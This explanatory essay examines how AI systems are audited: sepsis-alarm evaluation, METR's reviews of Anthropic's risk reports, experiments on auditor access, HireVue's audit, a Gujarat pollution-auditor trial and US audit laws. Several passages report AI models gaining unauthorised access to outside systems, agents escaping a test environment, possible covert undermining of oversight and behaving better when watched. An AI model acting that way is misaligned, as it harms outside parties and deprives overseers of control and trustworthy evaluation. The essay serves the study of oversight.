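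Observing a system in real use can also mislead. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates did not rise when the new model came into use. In hiring, if 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the employer can't tell from its records whether the model reacted to their names or to their experience. A paired test can separate the two, and it is much less artificial if the tester uses the employer's past applications and exact instructions.

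A deployer can also run the system silently, scoring real cases without showing anyone the results. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months before considering clinical use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using a version of the new Epic model without local retraining.

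Even with real patients and no interference, the Tufts result depended on how the researchers counted. When they judged the model once per hospital stay, by its highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alarms for each correct one. When they judged it repeatedly through the stay, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each correct one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. The first makes the model look better, partly because most patients without sepsis go home within hours and have little time to set off a false alarm.

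The two 2026 studies also support different conclusions about muting repeat alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alarms for a patient after the first, and their simulation of an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the total number of alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alarms should therefore include the muting in its silent test.

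## How an outside reviewer judged a frontier developer's risk report: METR and Anthropic

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. They can't check their estimates against past cases, as a hospital can with a sepsis alarm. In August 2026 one of these developers, Anthropic, published a long argument that the risk from its Claude models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the argument in October. It agreed that the risk was low but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this.

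### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026. One was Model 2, an unreleased model that staff already used heavily for tasks such as writing software and generating training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's October review examined the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with wide access to a company's systems might tamper with them or distort the results of safety research, making a later disaster more likely.

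Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

The company's argument sorts misalignment into three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known, because Anthropic has already seen it | Expected harm is low | Likely |
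| Unknown, severe and present across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Anthropic had looked for severe misalignment and found none, which is reassuring only if its tests would have revealed it.

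Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model is severely misaligned. If the tests catch 90% of such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If misaligned models can usually hide, and the tests catch only 20% of them, the same clean result leaves a chance of about 8%:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082

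Anthropic acknowledged this weakness. It listed as limitations that its models might be better at hiding, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. It also warned that relevant abilities could appear suddenly as models get larger. The company included a review of the assessment by its own model, Claude, but this is not an outside opinion.

### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. METR could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but it did not run its own tests or search Anthropic's records for this review, which the paper describes as "relatively lightweight".

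METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk.

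METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters more than the rating itself. A model that cannot carry out a complicated plan is fairly safe whatever its aims, but this reassurance weakens each time the developer builds a more capable one. Readers could have learned more about the next model from METR's agreement if the safeguards had persuaded METR. Someone who quotes only "METR agreed that the risk was low" leaves out the reason, which is the part most likely to go out of date.

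The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably, and only someone with the internal version could have corrected that impression.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's previous report, on the risk that its models could automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about internal use of the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

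In both cases the reviewer agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, which a simple pass or fail would have hidden. The reviews' narrow scope also limits their use to ordinary buyers. An employer that builds a screening tool on Claude learns nothing from them about how the tool treats applicants.

### Who controlled the text and who paid

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments before publication led METR to make minor changes, mostly to wording, but not to change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for responding this way to a critical review. Still, a veto affects what the public can learn even when a company does not use it, because readers never hear of the reviews that a company blocks.

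Most commercial auditors live on fees from the companies they assess, but METR is funded by donations. It still depends on the companies it assesses in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens for using them. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop cooperating, though it would have no fee to withhold.

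Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standards for accountants.

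He is right that METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. METR's ties to Anthropic are a real concern too, but its published record is evidence that they have not silenced it. METR called Anthropic's main safety argument far from adequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic changed METR's terms of access while the October review was under way. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published five days before the review, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can still redact some sensitive information. METR had agreed to do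 the misalignment review before this announcement, so the review's three authors worked under the old terms.

### More access, more redactions

METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it now disagreed on a more specific point, as it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

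Anthropic had said that self-improving AI might become a problem once AI had doubled the pace of progress. In August it judged that its models had not reached this point, though it admitted it was less confident than before. In May METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of that research itself. By November the two organisations disagreed about whether something like this speed-up had already begun.

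Readers cannot check most of the evidence for themselves. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

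In October METR saw one document and Anthropic removed nothing from the review, whereas in November METR saw far more but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. The second arrangement is probably better for the public if the reviewer is competent and independent, but it depends much more on those two qualities. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

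### What staff and reviewers each bring

Anthropic's staff train the models, run the monitoring and hold the records, which gives them a view of the systems that no outside reviewer can match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, reports that in the summer the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A set-up error had connected the models to the internet even though they had been told they were in a simulation.

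In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

An audit has the less obvious benefit of making the developer prepare records for an outsider. METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might not have found it then without that preparation. Anthropic did the wider search itself. A person reading one transcript per second without a break would need about 15 years to read all 481 million, so Anthropic used an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million and had Claude review those. The search therefore relied partly on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

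An outside reviewer's knowledge depends on what the company will share. For a March review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its October 2026 review was less extensive than either. A statement that METR reviewed a report can therefore describe quite different amounts of work, even for the same company.

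METR can also compare companies, which a developer's own staff cannot easily do. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Comparing the four may show that a practice one company considers normal is careless by the others' standards.

The largest difference is that METR could tell the public if it thought Anthropic's position was badly supported. Anthropic's staff may argue fiercely in private, but the published report gives the company's position.

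The terms of an engagement can limit that freedom. OpenAI set narrow terms for an outside inquiry after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

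### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor can use documents to check whether an argument is consistent and whether the evidence, as described, supports it. METR caught a miscounted survey answer this way. But an auditor who has only documents must trust that the company described its tests accurately and mentioned the bad results.

Black-box access lets the auditor run its own tests and see what the system does. Internal access can also include the model's activations, which are lists of numbers it computes in a series of layers between the input and the output, and the raw scores behind its answers. Karvonen and Marks edited activations to reduce bias.

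Goyal and colleagues measured how much internal access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. They measured most of the results by AUC, the same measure researchers used for the sepsis alarm, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results across 1,650 small models. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. An auditor calculating impact ratios for a New York employer would likewise gain more from data on a thousand more applicants than from the vendor's code.

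The second task was to catch a developer cheating by sometimes giving the auditor the model's answer to a different question from the one it had asked. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Also giving the auditor the raw score and then all the internal layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average, to roughly 0.69. An auditor who suspects a company might manipulate the test therefore has a strong case for seeing inside the model.

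The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models:

| What the auditor had | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to further layers added very little, so a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit without sharing the whole model. On average, more data made up for only some of the missing access.

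With the most data and full access, the auditors detected the kind of lie they had trained on with an average AUC of 0.99, but their average fell to 0.67 on new kinds. Extra access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the auditing network had learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

These were laboratory exercises, the first two with very simple models, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access. But the drop from 0.99 to 0.67 is relevant to METR's doubts. The misalignment that worries people most is a kind nobody has seen before, and an auditor with complete access to a model's internals might still not recognise it.

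### Four levels of assurance

A reader who hears that an auditor examined a frontier developer needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, suggests four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
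| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The October misalignment review, which relied on one company document, belongs at the bottom of this scale. METR's November work looks closer to AAL-2. Neither review could rule out that Anthropic had deliberately misled the reviewer, and according to the proposal, no auditor can yet do that.

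Under the proposal, auditors would examine a company's internal use of its models, its security and its decision-making, as well as its released products. They would disclose financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. An "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

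Three METR employees and two people from AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, helped write the proposal. Both organisations would benefit from more demand for audits, which gave them an incentive to overstate what current methods can do. The limits that the proposal places on those methods are therefore more persuasive.

### Secrecy, speed, cost and scarce experts

Some people who want strict audits object strongly to letting companies redact them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has lost the argument on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor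 of law, still expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

Some secrecy is legitimate because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full findings to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to the public. The evidence would then at least reach people other than the managers responsible for the criticised work, though a board also has reasons to keep bad news quiet.

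Embedding auditors in the company gives them better access but may make them less critical. Chiodo says auditors mainly need to talk to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's critical reviews do not show that embedded auditors stay critical, because METR did nearly all of that work before its staff had desks at Anthropic. Rotating the embedded team, or having a second team outside the company check its conclusions, might help.

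Audits also go out of date quickly. The misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, which is a long time at a company that keeps training new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. It also recommends combining occasional deep assessments with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident. This would be more useful than an annual report but more expensive.

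Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when users were presented as AI lab employees. Even in a thorough audit, an auditor identified to the model as one might therefore see somewhat better behaviour than the public does.

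The main difficulty is finding enough qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. By this standard, six evaluators cannot cover a frontier developer, however good their access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stresses expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Few people have that expertise, and many of them have worked at the companies they would audit or know people who do. If regulators applied accountants' rules on personal ties to AI auditors now, they would make the auditors more independent but also disqualify some of the people best able to do the work.

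## Who pays the auditor: HireVue's audit and an experiment in Gujarat

METR takes no fees from the companies it reviews, but most commercial auditors do. The company that pays an auditor usually also chooses it, negotiates the scope of the audit, decides who can read the report, and can hire a different firm the next year. The hiring-software vendor HireVue had all of these powers when it publicised an outside audit in 2021. Economists had already run an experiment with pollution auditors in India to test what happens when companies lose these powers.

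### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

HireVue sells video interviews and automated assessments of job candidates to employers such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs. Critics had accused its algorithms of bias and objected particularly to its analysis of candidates' faces. The company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on harmful algorithms.

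The audit covered one use of the software, an assessment for early-career candidates, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021). ORCAA (2021) says it met HireVue's experts and read the company's documents on how it prepared, validated and tested its algorithms. ORCAA also interviewed people with a stake in the system about their concerns, then listed tasks for HireVue to address each of the main ones.

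One person raised a serious concern that facial analysis might work differently for people who wear head or face coverings and send more of their applications to human review, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue had already decided to begin phasing out facial analysis by the time of the audit. The company was still testing how candidates' accents related to their scores, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), so the audit could not determine whether the software gave candidates with some accents lower scores.

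Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared this audit with the one at pymetrics. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he writes that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. ORCAA concluded from documents that the assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination. Engler thinks this work might count as a case study or review instead of an audit if the field had clear standards.

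### How HireVue described the result

HireVue (2021) announced in a press release that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted the report accurately, but an employer could easily think that ORCAA had tested all of HireVue's assessments, when it had only read the paperwork for one. ORCAA warned in the report that it was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms".

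Engler objected in an article for Fast Company, which Low (2021) reposted. He wrote that HireVue had used a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that the audit broadly verified an absence of bias. In his view, the audit had not examined the products that drew the criticism, including facial analysis and predictions of employee performance.

HireVue told The Markup that it had been open about the audit, because anyone could download the report and the press release said the audit concerned a specific use. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that HireVue had been willing to have its whole process audited, but ORCAA asked to focus on a single use to keep the discussions concrete. The two companies chose one that overlapped substantially with what most HireVue candidates went through. If her account is right, HireVue did not impose the narrow scope. O'Neil said she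 could not comment on the audit, so readers did not get the auditor's account of that decision.

ORCAA bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding. Its main finding referred to "the assessments" in the plural, and the caveat about scope was in a different sentence, so HireVue could quote the auditor word for word and still mislead readers. An auditor can make this harder by stating the limits in the finding itself, for example "HireVue's documents for its early-career assessment show no breach of the four-fifths rule, but we did not test the software".

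Readers also had to go through HireVue to see the report. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), from the audit firm, directed them to its client's website for a copy. Anyone who wanted the eight-page report first had to sign a legal agreement, and Engler said he had been forced to agree not to share it. He could say publicly that the press release went beyond the report, but he did not feel free to quote the passages that would have shown it.

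Engler still thought the audit had made HireVue slightly more transparent than a purely private review would have. He points to Amazon, which found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling anyone. A Reuters reporter made this public a few years later.

HireVue has since hired other auditors, including the consulting firm DCI, which it commissioned in 2023 to audit its algorithms under the rules then proposed for New York's Local Law 144. Modern Hire reports that the audit was to cover race, gender and combinations of the two, across several job levels and uses. Its scope was broader than that of ORCAA's audit, and it involved calculating results for each group, but HireVue again chose the auditor.

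### What a critical report can cost the auditor

None of this shows that ORCAA softened its findings to please HireVue. Engler notes that the more thorough of the two audits he discusses came from academics with other sources of income, while the less thorough one came from a firm that depended on fees from its clients. Two cases are too few to show that funding explains the difference, since the academics also had better access and used a different method.

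The incentive is easy to see, however. Suppose an auditor earns $60,000 a year from a client, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10% to 50%. The expected loss in next year's fees is:

0.4 × $60,000 = $24,000

A lenient report could cost the auditor $500,000 in other business if somebody exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected loss is only $5,000, so leniency is more profitable. The chance of exposure would have to rise to nearly 5% before honesty became more profitable. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but Engler's Brookings paper argues that the need to sell services ultimately determines which firms survive.

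Accountants have the same conflict of interest, but also some defences against it. If an accountant approves false accounts and the company collapses, investors lose money and the accountant's reputation suffers, as Ernst & Young's did when it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the German payments company Wirecard. Accountants can also be liable for negligence. But companies rarely collapse because their hiring software discriminates, and the applicants it rejects seldom learn of the discrimination. If a court finds that a tool discriminated, the auditor who cleared it shares the liability only if a contract says so.

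A client can also influence an audit without asking for a false statement. It can exclude a troublesome product, provide documents but no data, or demand to see the report before anyone else. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an auditing firm, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. Such a review can be harmless if the client may only correct facts and protect secrets. pymetrics and the companies METR reviewed had such rights, and their reviewers still published criticism.

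### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent the results to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

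- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- A separate team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

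Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same audit firms often worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the terms of the work rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, enough to move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This makes sense because they faced the largest penalties if reports were accurate, as Gujarat's regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

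The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the central pool. The repeat measurements alone might have made auditors report honestly for fear of being caught, or the higher fee might have let them do work they had previously skipped. The bonuses began only in the second year, so they cannot explain any improvement in the first, but the effects of the other three changes cannot be separated. A government that copied the payment pool without the repeat measurements should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

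### What carries over to AI

Random assignment deals with a problem that independent payment does not. Suppose that, because of differences in method and strictness, only 30% of qualified auditors would pass a certain hiring tool. An auditor picked at random has a 30% chance of passing it. If the vendor can interview five auditors first and work out how each would judge the tool, the chance that at least one of them would pass it is:

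1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Even if all five of those auditors were completely honest, the vendor could get a favourable report by choosing the right one. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a central pool would not prevent this if the vendor still chose the auditor.

Repeat checks would work well for the simpler kinds of AI audit. Under Local Law 144, a second auditor with the same applicant records should calculate the same impact ratios, much as a second technician should get a similar reading from the same chimney. New York City could recheck one audit in ten this way if employers had to keep the records. Rechecking the software itself would also require the exact version the first auditor saw, which is why Engler recommends that companies retain their deployed models and the data.

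The comparison with Gujarat is much weaker for frontier AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, so the researchers could tell which auditors were wrong. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, points out that it is notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. If two reviewers disagree about whether a model might secretly undermine its developer, a third cannot settle the disagreement by measuring again. A bonus for accuracy could then reward auditors for agreeing with whoever rechecks their work.

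Many firms could measure smoke in Gujarat, so it hardly mattered which one a plant got. But few people are qualified to assess a frontier AI model, so a random draw could pick someone who had worked for its developer. The developer would also have to reveal its most valuable secrets to a reviewer it had not chosen. Plants in Gujarat had a reason to respond to honest reports because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them, whereas a voluntary AI audit may go only to the company that bought it.

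### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

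The committee is a sensible feature because an auditor who reports to directors does not depend entirely on the managers whose work is under review. Listed companies already handle their financial audits this way. But the accord does not require the directors to show the findings to anyone else.

The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

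The accord's main gap is that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor could judge controls it had helped to design.

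She is right about the gap, but her firm sells AI assurance, including AIUC-1 audits. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would probably improve audits, but they would also favour established firms like hers over academics and small non-profits.

### California's two laws

In September 2026, California passed two laws that set rules for AI auditors. The rules cover auditors that companies choose to hire or that other laws may later require, but neither law requires a company to hire one.

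AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. A vendor that commissions a general fairness review for its marketing might therefore not need a registered auditor.

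The law bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from taking on an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit is not, by itself, such an interest. Someone who held a relevant post at a company in the past 12 months cannot audit that work. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client can apply once it ends.

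Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the audited company a report that covers the scope, the results, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is an improvement on a simple pass, but the company has no duty under the bill to publish the report or quote it fairly. A vendor could still advertise the most favorable sentence and leave out the limitations. An employer should ask for the full report, because the report of any covered audit will have a section on what the auditor did not assess.

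Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The state's Government Operations Agency oversees other auditors and can remove them from the registry. Auditors' employees can report misconduct, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

The other law, SB 813, creates a more selective status. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text.

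That rule prevents the crudest conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a pass. It does not remove the incentive in the $60,000 example, where the fee is fixed but a client who dislikes the findings may not come back. The agency must also consider whether the assessed company controls the organisation, and can develop stricter criteria before 2028.

Designated organisations will report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to include what they found at each company. Under SB 813, an audit done to a recognised standard is also relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Companies therefore have a legal reason to want a favourable audit.

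The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405, telling legislators that it was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The objection has some force, since a registration number may look like a seal of quality. To guard against this, AB 1405 requires the state to publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects requirements to follow, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

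### Illinois and the rival proposals

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of this one. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, so a bill may come in early 2027.

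The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. The draft has no legal force.

The arrangements that already exist compare with Gujarat's as follows:

| | Who may audit | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Environmental auditors | Random assignment | Central pool | State regulator |
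| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, not defined | Left to the company | Left to the company | Committee of the company's board |
| AB 1405 | Registered auditors, from 2029 | The company | The company, at a reasonable rate | The company |
| SB 813 | Organisations that the state designates | The company | The company, at a market rate | No duty to publish individual results |
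| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The law has publication rules |

None of the four American arrangements assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool. They mainly regulate the auditor's qualifications and personal ties, which is easier but leaves the client's main sources of influence in place.

Other proposals would take more control away from the company. Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic audits, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* that an independent board should certify auditors, set standards for their work and oversee it. She also suggests a national system for reporting incidents, which would help decide which AI systems need an audit first. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limits on how much of its income an auditor can get from one client, according to a summary of the paper. Such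 limits would reduce how much income an auditor loses if a client leaves.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The center describes proposals for a single body that would test AI systems, and for a government agency that would approve them before release. A single body would stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, but developers would need to lobby only one organisation, and its mistakes would affect every system it tested.

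### How a payment pool could work for hiring tools

A state could try the Gujarat design on hiring tools without waiting for agreement on frontier risks. Suppose 100 vendors each pay $30,000 a year into a fund. The state assigns each vendor an auditor from an approved list and pays $27,000 per audit. That leaves:

$3,000,000 − $2,700,000 = $300,000

If a recheck costs $15,000, the fund can pay for 20, so each auditor knows that one report in five will be rechecked. Vendors need not pay much more in total than if they hired their own auditors, although the state would also have to pay for administration.

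Vendors could no longer pick an auditor who knows their product, and some assigned auditors would need time to learn it. The state could reduce this problem by assigning only auditors with relevant experience. Gujarat's regulator found random assignment practical enough to adopt in 2015. For hiring tools, the state would first have to decide what auditors should measure, because rechecks can only catch errors in the figures the rules require.
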